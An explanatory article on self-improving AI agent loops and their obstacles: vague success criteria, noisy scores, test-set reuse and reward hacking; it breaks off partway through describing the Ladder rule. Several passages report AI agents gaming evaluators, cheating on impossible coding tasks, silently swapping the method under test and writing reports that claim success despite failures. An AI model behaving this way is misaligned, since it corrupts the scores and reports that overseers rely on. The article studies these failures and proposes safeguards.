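# Obstacles to evaluation-driven self-improvement of AI agents: weak or vague success criteria, reward hacking and loss of diversity

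## How AI agents are improved by evaluation

In evaluation-driven self-improvement, a program proposes changed versions of an AI agent, scores each version on a set of tasks, and builds further versions from the ones it keeps. People choose the tasks and the scoring rule, but the agent itself, or the language model inside it, does most of the redesigning. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, counted fewer than ten papers a quarter on self-improving AI at the start of 2024 and about 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

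### The parts of an improvement loop

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. It reads a file or an error message, chooses an action such as running a command, sees the outcome, and repeats this until it finishes or gives up. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and Σ is everything around the model: its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They call Σ the scaffold, though it is also commonly called the harness. Editing the text or code in Σ is quicker and easier to undo than changing θ, which requires slow and expensive training. Most of the self-improvement loops relevant here edit Σ and leave θ unchanged.

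The improvement loop is the cycle of proposing, scoring and choosing. A candidate is any version of an agent, program or method that the loop scores, and the archive is the stored set of earlier candidates from which the loop makes new ones. The evaluator is whatever produces the score. It can be a test suite, a benchmark, a simulator, a person, or an AI judge (a language model that grades another system's output). It applies a success criterion, a stated rule for what counts as a good result, such as "all the tests pass". The score only approximates the intended goal, which is what the people running the loop want. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as a process in which a system helps to produce a better version of itself, where "better" means better according to some evaluator.

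In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which would rely on mathematical proof instead of scores. It would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice. For instance, nobody can derive from the code whether a new testing tool will help a coding agent, because that depends on the task and on how the agent's model was trained.

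*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a theoretical limit on checkers that decide whether a candidate should replace an existing agent. A checker is sound if it approves only candidates that are truly better than the existing agent, and complete if it approves all such candidates. No computable checker that always returns an answer can be both sound and complete once agents are expressive enough to refer to themselves. The proof constructs a candidate that is an improvement exactly when the checker rejects it. Real candidates are rarely so contrived, and the theorem provides no estimate of how often an ordinary test suite errs.

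### One turn of the loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, replaces the proof with an experiment. It starts from one simple coding agent with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. In outline, the program runs like this:

```
archive = [(first_agent, score of first_agent)]
repeat 80 times:
    parent  = choose(archive)          # favour high scores, few children
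    child   = parent.modify(parent)    # the parent edits a copy of its own code
    results = run(child, tasks)        # the child attempts coding tasks
    s       = evaluate(results)        # share of tasks solved
    if child can still edit code:      # keep or discard
        add (child, s) to archive
```

To choose a parent, the program gives every agent in the archive a weight. If α is the share of tasks an agent has solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code, then

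weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and the chance of selection is the agent's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. High scores raise the weight steeply, and each working child lowers it. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets 0.5, while one that solves a fifth gets about 0.047, so the loop picks the better agent roughly ten times as often. Once the better agent has nine working children its weight is down to 0.05 and the two are about level. Other loops choose differently. The one in University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, since a useful edit may not raise the score at once.

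A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It then proposes one general improvement, written as a GitHub issue, a format programmers use to request changes to a software project. The parent makes the change to its own code, and the modified version is the child.

The child now attempts tasks from a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real issues from Python projects, and people have checked that each issue is solvable. A task counts as solved if the child's patch passes official tests that the child could not see while working. Running 60 of these tasks costs about $350, so children are tested in stages. Every child first tries 10 tasks, mainly to show that it can still edit code, and a child that passes tries 50 more. It goes on to another 140 only if it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two.

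The Darwin Gödel Machine adds any child that runs and can still edit code to its archive, however low its score. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of children met that standard. *Veritas* (2026) describes a stricter rule, used to improve a harness that writes verifiers for agents' tasks. Each round tries a single edit and keeps it only if the harness then agrees more often with the official labels on a set of validation tasks. A mechanical check also rejects any edit that could fit individual tasks, for example by naming one. Four of 32 rounds produced an edit that survived. The stricter rule is simple and prevents clutter, but a rule of this sort would have discarded two ancestors of the best agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, because each scored below its parent.

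### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

Over 80 turns in 2025, the system raised its agent's score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. The SWE-bench scores come from subsets of at most 200 tasks, and the Polyglot scores from the full benchmark. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose more, from 14.0% to 38.0%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

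The scores come from models of that time (Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench, o3-mini on Polyglot) and don't show what agents can do now. Only the harness changed, so they measure how much a loop can add without changing the model. Some of the changes were mundane. The first agent could only view or overwrite whole files, and its descendants gained the ability to view selected lines and replace a single string. Other descendants made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best.

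Part of the gain came from the agents getting better at editing themselves. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make every edit, instead of each parent modifying itself, the best scores were 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on Polyglot.

To check whether the loop had improved the agents or merely fitted them to the tests, Zhang and colleagues ran the finished agents in settings the search had not used. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the starting agent, and the one evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0%. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, while the starting agent with the same model solved 19.0%. These results are good evidence of real improvement. The Polyglot agent's gains carried over less well to other models. It beat the starting agent by 1.3 points with Claude 3.5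 Sonnet and by 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues also count these gains as signs of generality, which seems to overstate them. More likely, much of what the loop found on Polyglot made up for weaknesses particular to o3-mini.

### What else such loops change

Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 post on the blog Lil'Log, describes a progression in what these loops edit, from instruction prompts through structured context and workflows to harness code and finally the optimiser's own code. An early prompt loop, Promptbreeder, evolved both task prompts and the instructions for mutating them. At the last stage, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let the agent rewrite the procedure that produces its own modifications. They wanted to extend the Darwin Gödel Machine's method beyond coding, where getting better at the task also makes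 an agent better at rewriting itself, as getting better at poetry would not. Their extended system also improved at reviewing research papers and designing reward functions for robots.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs rather than agents. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the workflow. A programmer supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator. Language models propose changes, the evaluator scores them, and the best correct programs go into a database that is used to build later prompts. One result, a scheduling rule for Google's data centres, recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Another sped up a core calculation in training Google's Gemini models by 23%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026)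 reported uses in chip design, databases, DNA sequencing and power grids.

Similar loops can work on research methods. An agent proposes training techniques or experimental designs, runs experiments to test them, and keeps whichever score best.

Most successes are on tasks that can be scored quickly and exactly. Weng's examples are matrix multiplication, code for graphics chips, algorithm contests and data-centre scheduling. She writes that self-improvement loops struggle where evaluation is slow, ambiguous or based mostly on rules of thumb. Chen and colleagues find the same pattern across the literature. They rank checking signals by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and the demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal is more reliable.

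Speed matters because selection needs many trials. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and usually had it evolve search programs, each with a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds. One slow call to a language model could then lead to a search through millions of constructions using little compute, and the best construction determined the program's score.

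An exact score also has to distinguish attempts that are closer to a solution from those that are further away. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues could have counted the touching cylinders. That count is accurate, but it can give two different near misses the same score. A continuous score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster.

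The work needed to create such a score varies widely. Georgiev and colleagues typically needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer it toward valid solutions. Most of this difference probably comes from the problems themselves. For most of Georgiev and colleagues' 67 problems, the quantity to bound was already stated in the mathematical literature, whereas the experts worked out part of what they wanted by looking at early results.

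### Where three obstacles enter

Weng lists seven bottlenecks for self-improving systems: weak and fuzzy evaluators, context and memory management, neglect of negative results, diversity collapse, reward hacking, long-term success, and the role of humans. Weak evaluators, reward hacking and diversity collapse directly affect scoring and selection in the self-improvement loop, each at a different point.

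A weak or vague evaluator produces wrong scores, though the problem often starts earlier, when people write the success criterion. Weng's main example is research, where many claims have no fast and precise check, and taste, novelty and long-term value are even harder to measure. The loop uses each candidate's score whether or not it is accurate, so scoring errors affect which agent is chosen as the next parent. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, an agent that really solves 40% of tasks but scores 50% through luck or bad measurement gets a weight of 0.50 instead of 0.27, which nearly doubles its chance of passing on its code.

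Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that does not serve the intended goal. A proposed change that does this can be kept because the evaluator scores it as progress. A loop that optimises against unit tests may produce code that fits only those tests, and one that optimises against an AI judge may find tricks that work only on that judge. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that suggested improvements could read the benchmark's official tests, so it could in principle have passed the answers on to the next agent. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign that it had. Weng suggests keeping the evaluator and the system's permissions outside whatever the loop can edit, and using tests the agent never sees, audits of the agents' records and human review at important decisions.

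Diversity collapse is the narrowing of the candidates to variants of one or a few ideas. It results from how the search chooses parents and discards children. High-scoring candidates get more offspring, the offspring resemble them, and after enough rounds most proposals are adjustments to the same design. Keeping weaker candidates in the archive as well slows the narrowing. Weng considers the danger greatest in open-ended research, where the best path may at first score worse under the current evaluator. Weak or vague success criteria and reward hacking can speed up the narrowing, because candidates with inflated scores get more than their share of descendants.

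## Goals that are hard to turn into a score

Before an improvement loop can start, people have to turn their goal into a number. This is easy when they want a faster sorting program, but much harder when they want a helpful support agent, maintainable code or interesting research. Turning one of these harder goals into a number takes several choices, and each leaves out part of what people wanted.

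### From a goal to a number

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or ideology. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies their methods to AI evaluation and separates four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that lists observable signs and states how to combine them. The instrument is the procedure for detecting those signs, such as instructions for human graders. The measurements are the numbers the instrument produces.

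Wallach and colleagues' main example is text that demeans social groups. Evaluators choose which groups to cover, list telltale patterns such as comparing people to animals or diseases, and count how often the patterns occur. Choosing some groups leaves out others, and the list might omit common slurs or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", which disabled people would be more likely to notice than engineers would. A bug might also drop a pattern from the total. Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a loose idea to a benchmark, which makes it hard to know what the benchmark measures.

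Suppose a company wants a loop to build a good customer support agent, and by "good" it means that the agent resolves issues and is courteous. It measures the first by counting the tickets that customers don't reopen within a week, and the second by having people grade the agent's tone. Both measures can mislead, because a customer who gives up doesn't reopen the ticket either, and a grader may like phrases that customers find tiresome. The company must then combine the two scores. Agent A scores 0.80 on resolving issues and 0.60 on courtesy, and agent B scores 0.65 and 0.80.

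| Weights (resolving / courtesy) | Agent A | Agent B | Loop keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 0.740 | 0.695 | A |
| 50 / 50 | 0.700 | 0.725 | B |
| 30 / 70 | 0.660 | 0.755 | B |

A and B tie when 0.80w + 0.60(1 − w) = 0.65w + 0.80(1 − w), where w is the weight on resolving issues. A wins only if w is above 4/7, or about 57%. B therefore scores higher under equal weights, even though they may look neutral. Since later candidates descend from the winner, an unstated preference in the weights can decide what kind of agent the company ends up with.

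The scale used to score each quality matters as much as its weight. If more lenient graders gave A 0.70 for courtesy and still gave B 0.80, A would win under equal weights, 0.75 to 0.725. Averaging also lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. Under the 70/30 weights, an agent that resolved every issue but insulted every customer would score 0.70 and beat B. Requiring a minimum score for courtesy would rule out such an agent.

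*Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), a developer tutorial on OpenAI's website, shows how scoring choices can affect which prompt a self-improvement loop accepts. It improves the prompt of an agent that summarises sections of a drug-approval document. It scores each summary on four equally weighted measures: the share of the section's chemical names that reappear exactly, closeness to 100 words, textual similarity to the original, and a language model's grade for keeping the important facts. A prompt passes if three of the four scores clear their thresholds, or if the average reaches 0.85. On the first section, the original prompt averaged 0.805 and failed. Its second revision averaged only 0.762 but passed because it cleared enough of the individual thresholds.

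Three of the four scores tend to rise when a summary keeps more of the source. The model that rewrote the prompt was also instructed to preserve all explicit information. After five revisions, the prompt told the agent to copy the source's details, order and headings exactly, and not to "paraphrase, summarize, interpret" anything. Kwatra and colleagues conclude that the loop worked, but the final prompt forbids summarising, which is the agent's task. It is also unclear whether the loop's own scores improved. The original prompt averaged 0.805 on the one section where the loop tried it, and the final prompt averaged 0.802 on three others. The length score also contains an error. According to a comment in the code, a 200-word summary should get 0, but the formula gives it 0.2.

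### Criteria that change once people see results

People often can't fully state their criteria until they see outputs. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this "criteria drift". They watched nine practitioners use a tool called EvalGen to write automatic checks for a program that picked up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, out of a tweet and described each in a sentence. EvalGen suggested criteria, collected the practitioners' thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades on the program's outputs, and chose the checks that best matched those grades.

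Participants needed to grade some outputs to work out the criteria for grading them. Five of the nine changed their criteria as they went, adding new ones when they came across a new kind of bad output and reinterpreting the ones they had. Two participants began by failing any output that contained an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of the two admitted to failing some outputs just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

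An improvement loop is especially prone to this because it keeps producing new kinds of output. Changing the rule during a run also means that candidates scored before and after the change can't be compared. For example, an output with two proper nouns out of three fails the strict rule but passes the relaxed one. If the loop scored a parent under the strict rule and its child under the relaxed one, the child would appear to have improved even if its outputs were identical. The loop therefore has to rescore its stored candidates whenever the rule changes. This is easy if it has saved their outputs, but otherwise it has to run the agents on the tests again.

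Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because participants adapted them to the outputs they saw. But participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, on a small task, so the study can't show whether the changes would have become less frequent.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study of AlphaEvolve's users, followed people for longer. Besides the in-house experts, it covers 11 academic mathematicians who created more than 2,300 experiments in three months, or about 200 each. They described a problem in a chat window, an assistant drafted the evaluation function, and they corrected the draft after a brief test. One participant deliberately spent little time on the first description because it was easier to correct the assistant's guess. The log of a representative user shows many short runs, each with a changed set-up, before any that lasted several days.

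One mathematician wanted to find a small number of hyperplanes (flat cuts through a high-dimensional space) that together sliced every edge of a figure. As with the touching cylinders, a plain count gave the search too little guidance. The mathematician considered giving partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A member of the AlphaEvolve team then proposed a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could pass through incomplete arrangements and still favour complete ones. Only the score changed here, which is a milder problem than the one Shankar and colleagues saw, where the participants' idea of a good output also changed.

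The mathematicians had no strict limits on computing time. A team that can do only a few runs can't find its criteria by restarting 200 times, so it has more reason to look at sample outputs before starting the search.

### Results that arrive too late

Some qualities can only be judged long after a self-improvement loop needs a score. One is maintainability, which is how easily people can change and extend code. If the Darwin Gödel Machine had paused for three months in each of its 80 iterations to see how easy the code was to maintain, the run would have taken 20 years instead of two weeks. Loops that write software therefore rely on tests that return results immediately.

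Maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, try to judge maintainability in advance. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark the Darwin Gödel Machine used. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions.

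The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do. That caveat matters less for a loop that scores first attempts, because the loop counts the patch as a success whatever the agent might have done with feedback. The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers wrote many of them to check one specific change, so a different but valid solution may fail.

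A loop could use properties of the code itself as an early sign of trouble. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own code as the requirements change. It tracks verbosity (the growth of redundant or duplicated code) and structural erosion (the buildup of complexity in functions that are already complex). Pass rates can stay level while code becomes harder to extend. In the benchmark's illustration of one task, correctness falls from 1.00 to 0.10 as both measures grow.

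However, measures of this kind are poor predictors of how hard code will be to build on. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) takes a human's version and an agent's version of the same change and has an agent build a further change on each. Sometimes both versions pass their own tests, but the further change works only on the human's. Standard maintainability metrics generally don't explain the difference. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) also finds that no structural property it examined predicts trouble with the next task. Failures in the tests from earlier tasks do predict it. When those tests still pass, agents' code is as good a starting point as developers' code.

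The two studies differ on how much hidden harm remains once the tests pass. A loop can apply the later study, from October 2026, by keeping the tests from every earlier task and running them all after each change. This measures part of a delayed outcome sooner, but only for behaviour that somebody has written a test for. The study's chains were also only three changes long, which is short compared with the life of most software.

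### Judgments with no agreed test

Even experts can disagree about the novelty and importance of the same piece of research, and about the research taste it shows (a sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing). *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper. Six agents, mainly using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled stages such as forming hypotheses and judging results, while Anthropic's Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

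One failed project was supposed to test a planning method for environments that involve chance. The agents chose a simple grid game in which the new method and the existing one both avoided disaster almost every time, so the experiment could not show a difference between them. They also used only one random seed, so they could not separate a real effect from luck. When training was slow, Claude Code replaced the tree search that the project was meant to test with a simpler standard method. The agent that evaluated results noticed the swap and the uninformative game only after the experiment was over. In another case, the system went on to test a hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below published results.

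Trehan and Chopra attribute several of these errors to a lack of scientific taste, but many look more like missing checks. A program can easily require several seeds, a baseline close to its published performance, and a task on which the methods have room to differ, once somebody has thought of these checks. It can't so easily judge whether an idea deserves an experiment at all. The agents based one failed project on two earlier papers, and Trehan and Chopra asked researchers who wrote those papers about it. One called it worthwhile, while another had reservations and said it was among the first things they had tried. The study covers only four ideas and has no systematic counts, so it can't provide failure rates. It also used models from 2025, and newer ones may avoid many of these mistakes.

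*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) makes a broader argument about such judgments in alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems pursue what people intend. It calls a task "crisp" if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define what a bus looks like. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgment is systematically wrong, such as when deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future system's safety. If people reward AI systems for research that looks right to them, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that people don't notice.

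Review can remove many errors and still increase the share that are hard to see. Suppose 100 results each contain an error. Half of the errors are easy to see, and reviewers catch 90% of them. The other half are hard to see, and reviewers catch only 20%. After review, 5 easy-to-see errors and 40 hard-to-see ones are left, so the hard-to-see errors have gone from 50% of the total to 89%. Review is still worthwhile, because it removed more than half of the errors. The problem is worse if the system also adapts to what gets approved and produces more of the errors that reviewers miss. Building new candidates from approved ones creates that pressure even if nobody retrains the model.

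There is little evidence that this is already happening. Bowkis and colleagues cite models that cheat on impossible coding tasks or oversell unfinished work, but they acknowledge that many current errors are easy to catch, and people did catch these. The flaws in Trehan and Chopra's projects were also clear to people who looked closely. Direct evidence is hard to collect, because measuring how often reviewers are wrong requires knowing the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose but don't run experiments that would test the argument properly. These would use tasks that experts can judge and novices can't, or research questions that scientists settled after a model's training data ends.

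The argument also depends on how soon people discover their mistakes. Most 19th-century physicists believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing usually corrects such errors. They single out alignment because a wrong verdict could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. Few improvement loops carry that risk. If a company's support agent scores well but drives customers away, the company will eventually see its sales fall. The argument seems strongest for loops that do safety research, and weaker where failures are visible and people can reverse them.

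### Rubrics, feedback, smaller tasks and human review

The simplest remedy is a rubric, a written list of criteria that describes what earns each grade. Writing preferences down lets people dispute them. Shankar and colleagues tested such criteria as automatic checks on 100 product descriptions, 49 of which were bad. When people chose the criteria, four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while a fully automatic method caught 49% with nine checks. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On 84 outputs from a medical task, both methods caught only a third of the bad ones. Human choice of criteria therefore helped on one of the two tasks, and even the better set of checks would often give a self-improvement loop wrong feedback.

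People can test a rubric before they trust it. Wallach and colleagues list several ways, and three suit the support agent well. The courtesy score should agree with another trusted measure of courtesy. It should differ from measures of other things, such as reply length. It should also predict something outside the rubric, such as fewer complaints about rudeness.

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) starts from comments on agents' behaviour because people find these easier to provide than general criteria. One comment on a shopping task, for example, was that the agent did the right search but didn't sort by price. A language model splits each comment into separate points and links each point to what the agent did. Another model groups similar points into metrics, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. An AI judge then rates the agent's attempts on every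 metric that applies, though the judge can make errors.

To check the metrics, Zhu and colleagues measure coverage, the share of points in people's comments that match one of the judge's ratings. The best coverage was 60% for simulated social interactions and 88% for two sets of web tasks. Coverage was less than 5% lower on comments not used to create the metrics. Removing the examples from the metrics cut coverage by up to 30% on one dataset, so the definitions alone don't fully convey what the metrics mean.

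They also used the metrics in an improvement loop, on a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules. In each of three stages, people commented on 18 attempts at 6 of the game's 40 tasks. A model revised the agent's prompt to raise its scores on the metrics. The success rate across all 40 tasks rose by about 20%, then dipped in the third stage as the agent began to overthink. The loop never selected for success rate, so this rise is better evidence of improvement than a rise in the metrics would be. However, the test covered only one game and one model, and the 40 tasks include the 6 that people commented on.

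Coverage can't show what people failed to mention. Earlier researchers attributed 25% of failures on one set of web tasks to trouble with images, but AutoLibra missed this because it observes only the agent's behaviour. The method can add metrics as the agent changes, which helps when people discover new criteria. By default it doesn't change existing definitions, so it is less suited to cases where people reinterpret an existing criterion. The metrics also still need to be weighted.

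Splitting a vague task into parts works best when some parts are conditions that any good result must meet. One AlphaEvolve user asked for the best-scoring candidate with no violations, so a candidate couldn't make up for breaking a rule by scoring well elsewhere. The checks missing from Trehan and Chopra's failed projects could work the same way. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts will remain matters of judgment, such as how much an experiment on one system reveals about another.

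Combining the parts is also risky when their errors are linked. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as one in five. Similarly, three of the four scores in the summarising loop rewarded keeping more of the source, so their agreement was weak evidence that a summary was good.

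Human reviewers can notice things that no rubric mentions, but their time is limited. For AutoLibra, reviewers spent less than five minutes commenting on each attempt, so they needed at most four and a half hours for the 54 attempts in the puzzle game. At the same pace, reviewing 80 candidates on 60 tasks each would take up to 400 hours. A more realistic plan is to read a sample of outputs in every round, revise the criteria where necessary, and examine the finalists closely before adopting one.

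Reviewers also need to see more than the agents' own reports. In Trehan and Chopra's one successful project, a set of degenerate results went unflagged until a person stepped in. The agents' reports tended to declare success despite clear failures, and the evaluating agent had relied on them instead of the raw logs. Trehan and Chopra recommend checking the logs and original data directly.

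## Noisy scores and repeated use of the same tests

A clear success criterion, such as the share of tasks solved, can still produce a misleading score. An agent that solves a task today may fail it tomorrow, and 100 tasks are only a sample of the work people want done. An improvement loop adds to these errors by picking the highest of many scores, which is likely to be a lucky one, and by using the same tasks repeatedly.

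### The winner's curse

Suppose a loop tests 100 candidates on 100 tasks each, and every candidate has a 50% chance of solving any task. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured pass rate and the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

If 100 candidates each have a true success rate of 50% and are tested on 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 points and most will score between 40% and 60%. The loop keeps the highest scorer. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so that candidate should score about 50 + 2.51 × 5 = 62.5%. This would look like a gain of 12.5 points although nothing had improved. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the false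 gain to about 4. The number of candidates matters less. On 100 tasks, the false gain would be 7.7 points with 10 candidates and 16.2 points with 1,000.

The lucky score does more harm if the loop stores it as the score to beat. A later candidate with a true success rate of 55% has only about a 7% chance of scoring above 62.5%.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of a high score is usually deserved. The best estimate of a candidate's true quality shrinks its score towards the mean:

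estimate = mean + h² × (score − mean), where h² = V_true / (V_true + V_error)

V_true is the variance of true quality among the candidates, and V_error is the variance of the measurement error, which is the standard error squared. A loop can estimate V_true by subtracting V_error from the variance of the measured scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives that the top score is too high by (1 − h²) × s × κ on average, where s is the standard deviation of the measured scores and κ is the 2.51 from above (for 100 candidates). Any error that all the candidates share is added to this, but it averages zero on fresh tasks.

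If true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points around a mean of 50%, then on 100 tasks h², the share of score variance due to true quality, is 9/(9 + 25), or 0.26. The top-scoring candidate scores about 64.6%, but its true rate is about 53.9%. On 1,000 tasks, h² rises to 0.78, and the top-scoring candidate has a lower score, 58.5%, but a higher true rate, 56.7%.

Shrinkage corrects the candidates' scores but rarely changes which one is chosen. If all the candidates ran on the same number of tasks, it leaves their order unchanged. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of language-model leaderboards, likewise finds that correcting scores reduces their inflation but nearly tied models remain hard to rank.

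The same thing happens when a loop compares one candidate with its parent. A change that makes the agent worse by one standard error still has a 16% chance of scoring higher. In those cases its score is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the change appears to improve the agent by about half a standard error.

### How much agents' scores vary between runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two harnesses on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two settings for the randomness of the models' output. It ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

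The variation remained at temperature zero, a setting that should make a model always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of one). Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change a token, which then affects everything the model writes afterwards. For example, two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

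These deviations are smaller than they would be if an agent had the same chance of solving every task. For an agent that solved 34% of the 500 tasks, the formula above gives 2.1 points, but the measured deviation was 1.5. This is probably because agents solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and such tasks add little noise.

However, loops often use far fewer than 500 tasks. A deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks becomes about 4.3 points on 60, the number the Darwin Gödel Machine used for most of its comparisons. If 80 equally good agents each tried 60 tasks, the best would score about 10 points above the average by chance. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench, so luck can't explain most of the gain, but it could well have decided which of the better agents scored highest.

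Scores on other kinds of task vary at least as much. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, 11.5% of tasks for one model and 12.7% for another switched between pass and fail across two identical runs at temperature zero. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that one model scored 0.80 on one run of a task and 0.10 on another. If a loop tests an edited agent only on the tasks its parent failed, the edited agent will therefore pass some of them even if the edit does nothing.

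### How a hidden test set wears out

Repeating the same tasks averages out the luck of individual runs, but it can't show whether a candidate suits those tasks better than others of the same kind. Suppose an edit tells an agent to look for a configuration file that matters in 3 of the 100 tasks and almost nowhere else. The edit really does help on those 3 tasks, so repeating them won't remove the gain, and only new tasks can show that the edit rarely helps elsewhere.

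Hidden tests, which the agent never sees, give a fair estimate of its performance the first time they are used. Once a loop uses them to choose between candidates, it keeps edits that happen to score well on those tests and builds its next proposals on those edits. Each choice reveals a little about the hidden tasks, even if nobody reads them. This adaptive overfitting makes the scores less reliable with repeated use.

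In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues used random data to show how reusing a hidden test set can inflate scores. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets. The small chance correlations of the 500 attributes had added up, even though checking each attribute against hidden data seems like good practice.

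If people fix all k candidates in advance, the largest error in their scores on n hidden tests grows roughly as √((log k)/n). Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* that it can grow faster, as √(k/n), when later candidates depend on earlier scores. Their attack submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote of them for each question. The vote scores well on the hidden questions used for scoring but no better than chance on any others.

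Agent loops show some evidence of this. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) improved agents on one set of tasks and then introduced a second. GEPA, a method that evolves prompts, made strong gains on the first set, but they transferred weakly or negatively to the second. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), research agents could see individual validation examples and were told to push the validation score aggressively. They found strategies that failed without that access.

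Ordinary reuse is often less harmful. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a machine-learning contest on the website Kaggle and found little overfitting to the public leaderboard. They suggest that people learn very little about a hidden test set if they use it only to check whether their latest attempt is clearly better.

### The Ladder and reusable holdouts

Blum and Hardt turned that observation into a rule called the Ladder. With scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better, it works as follows:

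1. Store the best score released so far, R.
2. Score the new candidate on the hidden set.
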